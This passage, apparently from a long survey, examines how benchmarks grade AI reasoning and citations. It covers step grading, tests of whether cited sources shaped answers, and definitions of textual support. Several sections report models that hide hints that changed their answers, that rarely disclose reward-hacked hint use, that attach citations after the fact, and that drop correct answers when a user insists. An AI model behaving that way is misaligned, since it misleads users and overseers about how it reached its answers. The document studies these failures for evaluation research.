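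The method caught 51% to 64% of the problematic clinical statements, depending on the model that supplied the labels, but accepted only 52% to 59% of the good ones. Tossing a coin would give 50% for both. The method lets readers inspect the structure of an argument, but its verdicts are much less reliable than a proof checker's.

*LeanPRM* (2026) brings some of Lean's rigour to prose by using Lean to label reasoning steps, then training a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical language. These labels have a more solid basis than another model's opinion. However, the method can help only with claims that someone can express in Lean, so it can't be used to check, for example, what a mining company meant by "workers".

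### Unusual routes and corrected mistakes

Critics object that step grading penalises good reasoning that doesn't follow the expected steps, which is fair when graders match steps to a reference. Suppose the reference for the mine question has seven steps: the four figures, the two rates and the comparison. A system that takes both rates from the regulator's table leaves out the four figures, so it covers only three steps. Under the 7-plus-3 rubric it gets 3 points for its steps and 3 for its answer, or 6 out of 10, although its argument has no gap.

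A grader can avoid most of this by checking whether each step follows from the ones before it, whatever route the solution takes. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the right final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, a judge model's scores agreed more closely with human scores when it was given only the problem and the right answer than when it was also given the reference steps (0.608 against 0.436, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is surprising because the human graders' rubric awarded points for covering those steps.

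Grading each step is harder without a reference solution, though. After their experts hesitated over problems they couldn't solve themselves, Zheng and colleagues showed them reference solutions but still told them to verify each step of the solution they were grading.

Automatic searches for a valid chain of evidence can also miss one that exists. Kwon and colleagues built a program that looked for a complete chain behind each benchmark question, and it rejected 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the set. Some of the rejected questions had real defects, such as a missing fact or a wrong reference answer, but others were sound. For example, the program rejected a question about the home city of a newspaper that sponsored a peace initiative, even though the passages included both the newspaper's name and its city, Karachi.

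Mistakes that a system corrects need a different remedy. If a system writes 12/400 = 30% and then changes it to 3%, a label that records only the first error doesn't account for the correction. The method of Kohli and colleagues could even penalize the corrected line, because it treats a conflict with an earlier statement as evidence against the later one.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by having a language model summarise the reasoning before anyone grades it. The summary keeps the steps that lead to the answer and drops failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions the system later rejected. It would leave out the 30% slip, which the system corrected, but an uncorrected slip would stay and count as an error.

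Summaries can introduce errors. Wu and colleagues relied on the summaries that came with the solutions when they checked the training set, and two of the 50 flagged solutions they examined were correct but had a summary with a logical gap. A summary could also repair a gap in the original solution. That may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether a valid argument for the answer exists, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how the system reasoned, since even the original steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

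## Whether the stated support was actually used

A system that answers "Mine B" from memory can attach the two annual reports afterwards and write a calculation from their four figures. It gets full marks for its citations and steps, but the calculation doesn't describe how it reached its answer, so those marks measure how well it presents an answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it an unverified assumption that a cited document influenced the statement beside it.

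Those citations aren't faithful, because the reports support the answer but didn't influence it. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and has a causal effect on it.

Text can also influence an answer without supporting it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined how the model Gemma 3 explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs *a* and *b*, so the names "max" and "min" had led it to the wrong answer.

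### Removing or changing the source

A researcher can test whether a cited source influenced an answer by removing the source and asking the question again, as Faizan and Alharthi did. (Ma and colleagues also mask evidence, but to find out what a question requires, not what a tested system used.) If a system no longer answers "Mine B" once Mine B's report is gone, the report probably influenced the original answer. If the answer stays the same, the system may still have used the report the first time, because it might now be relying on memory or on the regulator's table, if that is among the remaining documents.

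Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, get around this by making the documents disagree with the model's memory:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. The researchers find a number, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages.
3. The model answers again. If it gives the false number, it relied on the passages. If it gives the original number, it relied on memory. The researchers discard answers that contain neither number.

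The researchers tested six fairly small models. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, took 1.2% of its claims from memory. The largest model in the same family took 13.3%, and a model from another family took 15.7%. Four of the six models cited a source for 89% to 100% of these remembered claims, about as often as they did for claims from the passages.

The rates depend on how far the new number is from the original. One model gave the original date in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model can read a passage carefully and still reject an absurd date, so the test partly measures how plausible the change is. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model reported the false number, gave the one it recalled and disputed the source.

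An early version of the test also left passage titles unchanged. The text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029, and a model that took "2016" from the title would seem to be answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking support can't detect remembered claims, because four automatic entailment checkers failed to tell them apart from other claims. This makes sense for unaltered passages, which agree with the remembered answer, so the support has no fault to detect. But altered passages conflict with the remembered answer, and a checker should have detected that. For one model, none of the 35 passages cited for remembered claims contained the number in the claim. The failure on altered passages is evidence that these checkers are weak, not that checking support can't detect remembered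 claims.

The researchers then used their labels to check how well a removal test works. They removed one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the model became to make the claim. The test ranked a remembered claim and a passage-based one in the right order only 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Changing the source is therefore the better test, but it still doesn't show whether the model used the source for its original answer. One model could answer 220 of the questions without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases, so passages can override its memory. But when the original passages and its memory contained the same number, either could have produced the answer.

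### Planting words in the wrong source

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model attaches citations by matching words. They asked Command R+, a large model trained to produce cited answers, real questions that Wikipedia can answer. They then took a short phrase from one of its answers, usually two to four word fragments long, added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. If the model now cited that document for the same statement, they took this as a sign that the model had written the answer first and matched a citation to it afterwards.

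The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article was still available.

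This happened with 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because the models differ and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control in which they planted nothing. It mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another statement. Without planting, the model cited all of these documents somewhere in its answer, so the 79% to 90% it cited after planting is not evidence that planting caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rate was 11% to 20%. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such documents is hard to interpret without a similar control.

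Moved citations also have a more innocent explanation. The prompt limited the model to the numbered passages, and one of them did contain the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and had not checked by hand how often it applied. The test is good evidence that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it doesn't establish that the model ignored the article when it first cited it.

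The same study included three search agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards only for correct answers. Their citations were no more faithful than the original model's.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers test written reasoning differently. Suppose they add to the mine question that a professor of mining believes the answer is Mine A. If the system switches from "Mine B" to "Mine A" but its explanation mentions only the injury counts, the explanation has left out something that probably changed the answer.

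Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They used the worked examples in the prompt to bias models towards an answer, and the models gave that answer with an explanation that never mentioned the bias, according to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

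Those figures come from a summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish them for others to run. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and in each case a judge model checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

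Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, against 39% in the earlier one, but these results don't show that models have become more candid. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a looser standard of judging and possible updates to the model. A second method of judging the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%.

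Users may also miss a model's acknowledgement of what influenced its answer, because many systems show the answer but not the working that came before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its working in 55.4% of these cases, and nowhere in 11.8%.

Some unfaithful explanations are easy to spot. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes reasoning that leads correctly towards the right answer and then ends abruptly with the biased one. A grader who checks each step would catch this, since the reasoning doesn't support the final answer. Unfaithful explanations are harder to spot when the hint has also distorted the reasoning into a plausible argument.

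### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether models use the reasoning they write by cutting it off after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point. If a model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the model may have chosen its answer before writing the reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

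They also put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. One problem asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own one and 24% of those own four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model was clearly using its written steps, since it calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead.

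A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion on seven of the eight sets of questions. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without the reasoning steps. A strong model might compare the two mines correctly without writing anything down, and its written calculation would then be valid but unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after a decision can still accurately describe how the model made that decision.

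Corrupted text can also mislead a model that wasn't relying on the original. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that inserting a wrong final value disrupted answers more than cutting off the end of the reasoning, because models often copied the wrong value. If a researcher changes the last line of the mine calculation to "Mine A" and the system repeats it, this shows that the system read that line, but not that its original answer depended on the calculation.

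### Evidence that was available but not decisive

A system can also have the right evidence and follow something else. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open-weight models passages that contained the answer to each question. In one condition, the conversation also included a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier without evidence, stated confidently in the form "The answer is X." In another, a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The models had no search tools in this part of the study.

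| Model | Questions | Correct answers lost to the earlier error | Correct answers gained | Net change, in points | Net change when a user insisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 10 | 10 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron | 523 | 102 | 18 | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 542 | 7 | 1 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | 493 | 17 | 7 | −2.0 | −12.6 |

Each model answered only once per condition, so some of the switching is due to chance. Qwen3.5's ten losses and ten gains are consistent with that, but Nemotron's 102 losses and 18 gains are too lopsided for chance alone to explain. The passages were identical with and without the suggestion, so a benchmark that only recorded whether the model received the right evidence would miss the problem. Checking the final answer or its support would catch it, but only if the test included a wrong suggestion.

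Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, studied a similar problem in coding agents with a memory system, which adds stored notes from earlier work to the agent's input. They analysed 8,000 recorded attempts at software repairs, made with three memory systems in four configurations. The agents did not use between 51.3% and 79.7% of the relevant notes, depending on the configuration. Their success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without any memory.

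A judge model checked each recording for an action or remark that it could trace to a particular note. The researchers didn't remove notes and rerun the agents. A note that only made an agent more confident in an existing plan would count as unused, so the figures are better read as the share of notes that left no visible trace. Of the 383 attempts in which a note helped, 89 still failed.

### When influence matters

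A system that remembers "Mine B" and then finds the two annual reports to cite has done nothing wrong, just as a historian can remember a date and then find a source for it. The mine inspector can open the reports, check the four figures and do the division. If the figures are reliable, Mine B had the higher rate, however the system reached its answer. Rejecting the citations because the system already knew the answer would deprive the inspector of good evidence.

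A model can use its stated reasoning and still reach a wrong answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) classified the reasoning as faithful for 189 of 393 wrong answers and unfaithful for 185 of 790 right answers. Someone verifying a single claim needs the source to support it, whether or not the model used that source to reach the claim.

This reply is weaker when sources disagree. A system that starts with an answer can search ten newspaper articles for the one that agrees and cite only that. The inspector would see real support but not the nine articles against it. Searching for contrary evidence addresses this problem more directly than testing whether the cited article influenced the answer, and it also helps when a system did not start with an answer but overlooked some sources.

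Influence matters much more to someone who wants to predict what the system will do next, such as whether it will follow next year's reports if they reverse the ranking. The altered-number test measures how the system responds to this kind of change. Karvonen and colleagues similarly judge an explanation by whether it helps predict how a model will respond to a changed prompt. They gave a second model three tools for reading the first model's internal activity, and none of them improved its predictions. For now, changing the prompt is a more dependable way to find out how a model will respond.

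Whether a system used the support it cites also matters to developers and auditors. If a wrong answer came from a model's memory, correcting the cited document won't fix the answer. And if an inspectorate uses a system to choose which mines to visit, an auditor may want to know whether the owner's name affects the choice. Several mines might have safety problems that justify a visit, so the system could give true, well-supported reasons for every choice and still favour one owner. The auditor could check for this by changing the owners' names and running the system again.

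These tests are better at measuring how a system behaves over many questions than at judging a single answer. Abbas and colleagues tried to build a detector for individual remembered claims, but at best 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory. A benchmark can therefore score support for each answer, but it should report influence as a rate for the whole system, along with the kind of change used to measure it.

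## What it takes for a source to support a claim

A benchmark that scores support needs a test that different graders can apply in the same way. Requiring a source to give a reader sufficient grounds for a claim doesn't specify how much is sufficient. Suppose Mine B's report states that the mine had 10 injuries and 250 workers. Does the report support "Mine B's injury rate was 4%", a figure that doesn't appear in it? Does it support "one worker in 25 was hurt", when one worker could have had several of the injuries?

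### Three definitions

Entailment is the strictest standard. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the linguists' definition, which requires the claim to be true under every interpretation that makes the source true. The 4% figure meets this standard if "rate" means injuries divided by workers, but the claim "One worker in 25 was hurt" does not.

An entailed claim can still be new to a reader. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows from the axioms of mathematics although nobody knew it was true until Andrew Wiles proved it. So a grader who applies strict entailment can't reject the 4% just because the report doesn't state it.

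Datasets for testing entailment have often used a looser standard. The guidelines for an early dataset, which Poliak quotes, accepted inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)". In one of its examples, the source text mentions 60,643 interviews with adults, and the claim that more than 60,000 adults were interviewed is labeled "entailed", although some people might have been interviewed twice. The claim "one worker in 25 was hurt" might also pass by that standard.

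Natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling how one text relates to another, uses three labels. In the guidelines of *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a claim is entailed if it is definitely true given the source, contradicted if it is definitely false, and neutral if the source doesn't provide enough information. If the source reports 10 injuries, "fewer than 20 injuries" is entailed, "no injuries" is contradicted, and "the injuries were minor" is neutral.

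Many automatic checkers learned these labels partly from photo captions. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), workers read a photo's caption and wrote one that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Judging captions of everyday scenes takes less care with numbers and conditions than judging claims against a clinical guideline.

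*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) points out that "neutral" covers two situations. An annotator may find no strong reason for either of the other labels, or strong reasons for both. A report that omits the number of injuries is neutral in the first sense, and one that gives 10 in a table and 14 in the text is neutral in the second. A reader needs another source in the first case and an explanation of the conflict in the second.

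The third definition, "attributable to identified sources", is Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. A grader must first be able to understand the sentence in context and restate it so that it stands alone. The sentence passes if a listener would then affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", that it is true according to the source. That level could be set close to strict entailment or close to "very probable", so the definition doesn't decide the case of the one worker in 25. The instructions to annotators were strict, though. Under them, a source that says New York's subway opened in 1904 does not support "late 1904".

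### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into a score that a program can compute. In their benchmark, ALCE, a system answers a question and cites 100-word passages after each sentence. An NLI model, written φ, returns 1 if a text entails a statement and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement *s* with a set of citations *C*:

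recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, otherwise 0

citation recall = sum of recall(*s*) / number of statements

The model reads all the passages in *C* together. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support it without *c*:

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, otherwise 0

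citation precision = sum of precision(*c*) / number of citations

Here are the scores for a three-sentence answer with four citations, assuming that the NLI model can divide:

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mine B had 10 injuries among 250 workers, a rate of 4%." | Mine B's injury table; Mine B's staffing table | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| "Mine A had 12 injuries among 400 workers, a rate of 3%." | An overview page with both of Mine A's figures; a page about safety training | 1 | 1 and 0 |
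| "Mine B therefore had the higher rate." | None | 0 | – |

Citation recall is 2/3 (0.67) and citation precision is 3/4 (0.75). Neither of Mine B's tables supports the first sentence alone, but removing either one would leave the sentence unsupported, so both count as precise. The page about safety training adds no support, so it doesn't count. A second overview page with both figures would have counted as precise, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalise writers who cite extra sources for an important claim.

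The formulas penalize incomplete evidence heavily. If the system leaves out Mine B's staffing table, the first sentence no longer counts toward recall, and the injury table no longer counts toward precision even though it still confirms the 10 injuries. Recall and precision both fall to 1/3.

A useful citation can also count as irrelevant when the evidence is complete. If the second sentence also cited Mine A's injury table, the table would score zero, because it supports only part of the sentence and the overview page already supports all of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but couldn't fix it, because no available model could reliably recognise partial support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compares ALCE's rule with a revised one. For GPT-3.5, citation precision was 39.5% under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under the revised one, while recall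 differed by less than three points.

An answer can score high for support without being useful. When Gao and colleagues copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result, recall and precision were both 98.7%. But the copied text contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's own responses. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately.

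### The objection to entailment as a measure of citations

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment is a poor proxy for citation quality. An entailment test checks only the passages a system cites, not the others it could have cited. For example, citing a science-fiction script that explains inertia gets a full score even if the system also retrieved a physics book. A citation that supports half a sentence can score zero even if no better source exists, although it helps a reader more than no citation would.

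Some sentences also don't need a citation, such as those that repeat the user's question, state that the system found no answer or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences. "Mine B therefore had the higher rate" is a conclusion of this kind, and leaving it out of the count would raise the example's recall from 0.67 to 1. Annotators traced 13% of the sentences they examined to something other than the retrieved passages.

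This exemption is reasonable for conclusions and repeated questions, but it also covers the 3.1% of sentences whose facts come only from the model's memory. One example gives the molecular formula of phenol in an answer whose sources give only its molar mass. An inspector would want to be warned about a fact without a source, and leaving it out of the score removes that warning.

For the remaining sentences, annotators rated citations from 1 to 5, considering missing evidence, redundancy and the credibility of the source. Xu and colleagues' automatic metric had a correlation of 0.731 with these ratings, compared with 0.409 for an entailment-based recall score. Part of the difference comes from the models behind the metrics, since an existing recall metric that also used GPT-4o reached 0.607. Their metric also has an advantage because it follows the same principles as the annotators' instructions.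 The experiment is good evidence that people value other things in a citation besides support, but it doesn't show that entailment is a bad test of support.

### Support in parts

A source can support only part of a claim. If a table reports 10 injuries at Mine B but gives no dates, it supports the count in "Mine B had 10 injuries, mostly in winter" but not the season. ALCE's recall score gives no credit for partial support. *Where did you get that?* (2025) uses the labels full, partial and no support, and *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses a scale from −1 for fully refuted to 1 for fully supported.

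Claims that are partly wrong need a further rule. Suppose a system writes "10 injuries among 300 workers", but the source gives the number of workers as 250. *Where did you get that?* records refutation separately from support, so this claim could be both partly supported and refuted. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks clinical answers against quotes from guidelines, labels a claim "contradicted" if the quote contradicts even one point.

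How partial support is scored can greatly change a result. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, the audit rated 41.2% of DeepSeek-V4's citations as supporting the claim and 45.8% as partly supporting it. The model's support rate is therefore 41% if only full support counts, or 87% if partial support is included.

Sometimes the support is complete but spread over several sources. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both, although only the second contains the date. Models often leave out a document like the first. When GPT-5.2 answered correctly, it cited all the needed evidence for questions that needed one document, but only 87% of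 the needed evidence on a set of questions that needed two to four.

Graders can miss joint support too if they judge each passage separately. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge model reached the right verdict but marked each of two passages as partial support. Neither passage met the requirement for support on its own, although the two together did.

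Standards may differ on whether a source supports a claim that readers must calculate from it. Rashkin and colleagues accept a date of birth and a release month as support for the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. *MedCite* (2025) instead requires the citations to address every key term directly and support it explicitly, which might rule out a 4% rate that no source states. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a judge model sometimes withheld a verdict when it had to divide two stated counts to check a percentage. The study tentatively concludes that the judge used a stricter standard of proof than the people who wrote the reference labels.

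Refusing to divide would be a mistake in the mine question, because the calculation is certain once the figures are comparable. A better rule would accept the 4% but ask the system to show the division, so that a reader can check that both figures cover the same workers.

### Qualifiers, context and background

A system can change a claim by dropping a few words. *SemanticCite* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a source says regular exercise reduces the risk of heart disease "by up to 50% in some studies", with varying results. A writer cites it for the claim that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction. The paper classes this as partial support that needs minor revision. That seems too lenient, because the source gives no grounds for a guarantee and a patient might act on one.

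*Verifiable by Construction* has the judge decide whether a faulty claim overstates a point in the quote or adds a point that isn't there. A writer can fix an overstated claim by softening it, but needs another source to support an added point. Developers can also try to prevent such faults with a prompt like the one in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), which tells a model to state the conditions behind each finding, report disagreements between sources and avoid overly firm conclusions.

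Pronouns in either the answer or the source can make it hard to judge whether the source supports the answer. "He was 25 years old" is unclear without the earlier conversation, which identifies "he" as George Harrison. Rashkin and colleagues have annotators interpret the answer before seeing the source, so that they don't use the source to fill in what the answer leaves unclear. In another case, the answer was that Ann Veneman had won an award, but the source mentioned only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five annotators rejected the citation because the source might have been about someone else.

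*Verifiable by Construction* lets the user's question show whom a claim is about but never counts the question as evidence. This is sensible because a system could otherwise support a false assumption by citing the question that contained it. Clear writing also makes support easier to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), much of the disagreement about support between researchers and a judge model came from claims that were hard to interpret.

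Readers also bring their own knowledge to a source. One news summary in Rashkin and colleagues' tests said that Blackpool's football team was bottom of the Championship, England's second division. The article said only that the team would probably play in League One, the division below, next season. Someone who follows English football could infer from this that Blackpool would finish near the bottom, but not that it was last. The annotators rejected the claim.

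Some graders forbid all outside knowledge, but nobody can follow that rule literally, because even reading "10 injuries among 250 workers" takes knowledge of words and numbers. A workable rule would allow whatever the intended reader certainly knows and require a citation for anything that reader might have to look up. Under this rule, the same claim would need different citations for a mine inspector than for a member of the public.

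### Missing evidence and claims about sources

Suppose a system claims that nobody died at Mine B last year. A table with the entry "Deaths: 0" supports this. A report that never mentions deaths supports it only if the report would have mentioned any that occurred, and a page about staff training doesn't support it at all. *GANDR* (2026), a tool for checking legal answers, leaves open how to handle negative claims, because there may be no passage to cite. One solution is to make a weaker claim, such as "a search of the regulator's register found no deaths at Mine B", and cite the register and the search date.

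Evidence can also concern a claim's origin rather than its content. In some cases in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the evidence showed that a story had started on a satirical or fabricated news site. The reference label was "refuted", but the judge model disagreed because the passages contained nothing about the event itself. The judge was right under strict entailment, since an invented story could happen to be true. The label is still more useful to a reader deciding whether to believe the story.

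The claims "Mine B reported a rate of 4%" and "Mine B's rate was 4%" differ in a similar way. The report proves the first claim even if it contains a misprint, but it only supports the second.

### Sentences, claims and passages

Suppose a source supports only the two numbers in the sentence "Mine B had 10 injuries, 250 workers and a new safety director." The sentence gets 0 if it is scored as a whole and 2/3 if it is scored as three claims. Scoring the claims separately also lets the reader see which one lacks support.

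Splitting can also hide a fault. "Mine B had the higher rate because it ran night shifts" might become "Mine B had the higher rate" and "Mine B ran night shifts". Sources could fully support both, but the claim that the night shifts caused the higher rate has been lost. The human check of *GANDR* could not detect such losses because the annotators saw only the claims the tool had produced. Sentences that are accurate separately can also mislead in the wrong order, so Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge each news summary as a whole.

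The size of the cited text matters too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four models complete documents divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models cited chunks by number, and a judge model scored each statement in two ways:

- Recall is 1 if the cited chunks together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't.
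- Precision is the share of cited chunks that contain relevant information.

Precision and recall combine into an F1 score, as in *SIN-Bench*. To avoid rewarding models for citing more text, Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar numbers of sentences. Chunks of four or eight sentences usually scored best. When Llama-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement, its F1 was 0.372 with one-sentence chunks and 0.667 with eight-sentence chunks. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

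Wang and colleagues suggest that single sentences cut a claim off from its context. In one example, a model cited the sentence that named Alberic III but not the neighbouring sentences that described the relationship in question. That is plausible, but two features of the comparison also favour large chunks:

- Precision counts chunks, not sentences. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, three of which are relevant and fully support the statement. As eight chunks, they have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of 0.55. As one chunk, the same text scores 1. The recall score doesn't have this problem, because it judges all the cited text together.
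- The statements may differ in difficulty. With eight-sentence chunks, one citation is enough to reach eight sentences. With one-sentence chunks, a model has to choose eight separate citations, which it probably does mainly for broad claims that are harder to support.

The results are therefore better evidence that chunk size affects scores than that it affects how well models find support. Chunk size can also change how models rank. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B beat the much larger Llama-70B with two-sentence chunks (0.536 to 0.398) but lost to it with four-sentence chunks. A benchmark should report its chunk size and compare systems only at the same chunk size.

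### Pages, abstracts and summaries

A grader may read less of a source than whoever wrote the claim. The annotators for *MedCite* and the judge models for *OpenBioRQ* read abstracts instead of full papers. If a paper reports a side effect only in its results section, these graders would mark a correct citation as unsupported. The finding that 45.8% of DeepSeek-V4's citations gave partial support may therefore be due as much to the graders reading only abstracts as to the model's citations.

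Systems also often read shortened text. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT summaries of ten passages instead of five full passages, it found slightly more of the expected answers, but its citation recall fell from 73.6% to 68.9%. With short extracts, citation recall fell to 65.3%. They attribute the drop to information lost in shortening.

A more serious problem arises when the grader checks the answer against the summary. Suppose a program summarises Mine B's report as "night shifts raised the injury rate to 4%", and a system repeats this and cites the summary. A grader who reads only the summary will find the claim fully supported, even though the report never mentions night shifts. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with a generated summary as evidence of support from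 the original source.

Mody scored citations under two views. The "emitted" view compares a claim with the text that the model read, and the "grounded" view traces that text back to its original sources and compares the claim with them. On 944 questions, one program shortened the sources to about 8% of their length, and citation precision was 0.86 in the emitted view and 0.12 in the grounded view. Precision was 0.49 in both views for a method that selected original sentences without rewriting them.

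The table gives the average share of claims in an answer that an NLI model judged unsupported, depending on the text it checked:

| Text used for checking | Generated summaries | Selected original sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The text that the model read | 17% | 46% |
| Source sentences that the shortening program had recorded | 100% | 46% |
| Recorded source sentences or, if there were none, sentences found afterwards | 88% | 46% |

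Summaries look much better than selected sentences in the first row and much worse in the others. The 100% arises because the summarising program didn't record which sentences it had used, and under the rules, claims without a recorded source counted as unsupported.

The 88% is also uncertain because of how Mody looked for each summary's source. Mody took the ten passages with wording most similar to the summary and kept each one that, according to the NLI model, supported the summary by itself. This method can miss paraphrases, and it rejects summaries that combine facts from two passages, as good summaries often do. It found a source for only 41% of the summaries.

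Mody also warns of circularity, because the same NLI model chose the source passages and then scored the citations. If it misreads a passage in the first step, it will probably misread it in the second. A check of 200 questions with another NLI model also found a gap between the two views, but no human checked the results. So the experiment shows that checking summaries can greatly inflate a score, but not that 88% of the claims had no support in the sources. A system can avoid most of the problem by linking every summary to the source sentences behind it and letting graders check those sentences.

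### What a convention can settle

Many disagreements about support are over what the word means. Two graders who report support rates of 41% and 87% may agree about every citation and differ only over whether partial support counts. Benchmark designers can settle such differences by stating how they treat partial support, arithmetic, the user's question and sentences without citations, and which unit and which text they check. Much of the dispute between ALCE and CiteEval is also over the meaning of "support", and would disappear if benchmarks separately scored whether a source supports a claim and whether it was a good source to choose.

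Even if every benchmark stated its rules, people would still disagree about how probable a source must make a claim, what a reader can be expected to know, and when something's absence from a report counts as evidence. Rashkin and colleagues compare these disagreements to the legitimate ones that journalists, researchers and judges have. The right answer often depends on how the reader will use the claim. "One worker in 25 was hurt" is close enough for an inspector deciding which mine to visit first, but not for an insurer who has to pay each injured worker.

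## How well people and models judge support

A definition of support is only useful if graders can apply it. Two people with the same instructions can read Mine B's report and disagree about whether it supports "Mine B's injury rate was 4%", perhaps because one of them missed the row with the number of workers. Careful people miss things, as FEVER's annotators did. Most benchmarks now use models to judge support, so their scores depend on how often those models are wrong.

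### People and GPT-4o on the same citations

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared human and model judgements of answers from 45 systems. TREC's human assessors read each sentence with the first passage it cited and chose full, partial or no support. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. On 22 topics the assessors worked without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of 6,742 labels came out as follows:

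| Label | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

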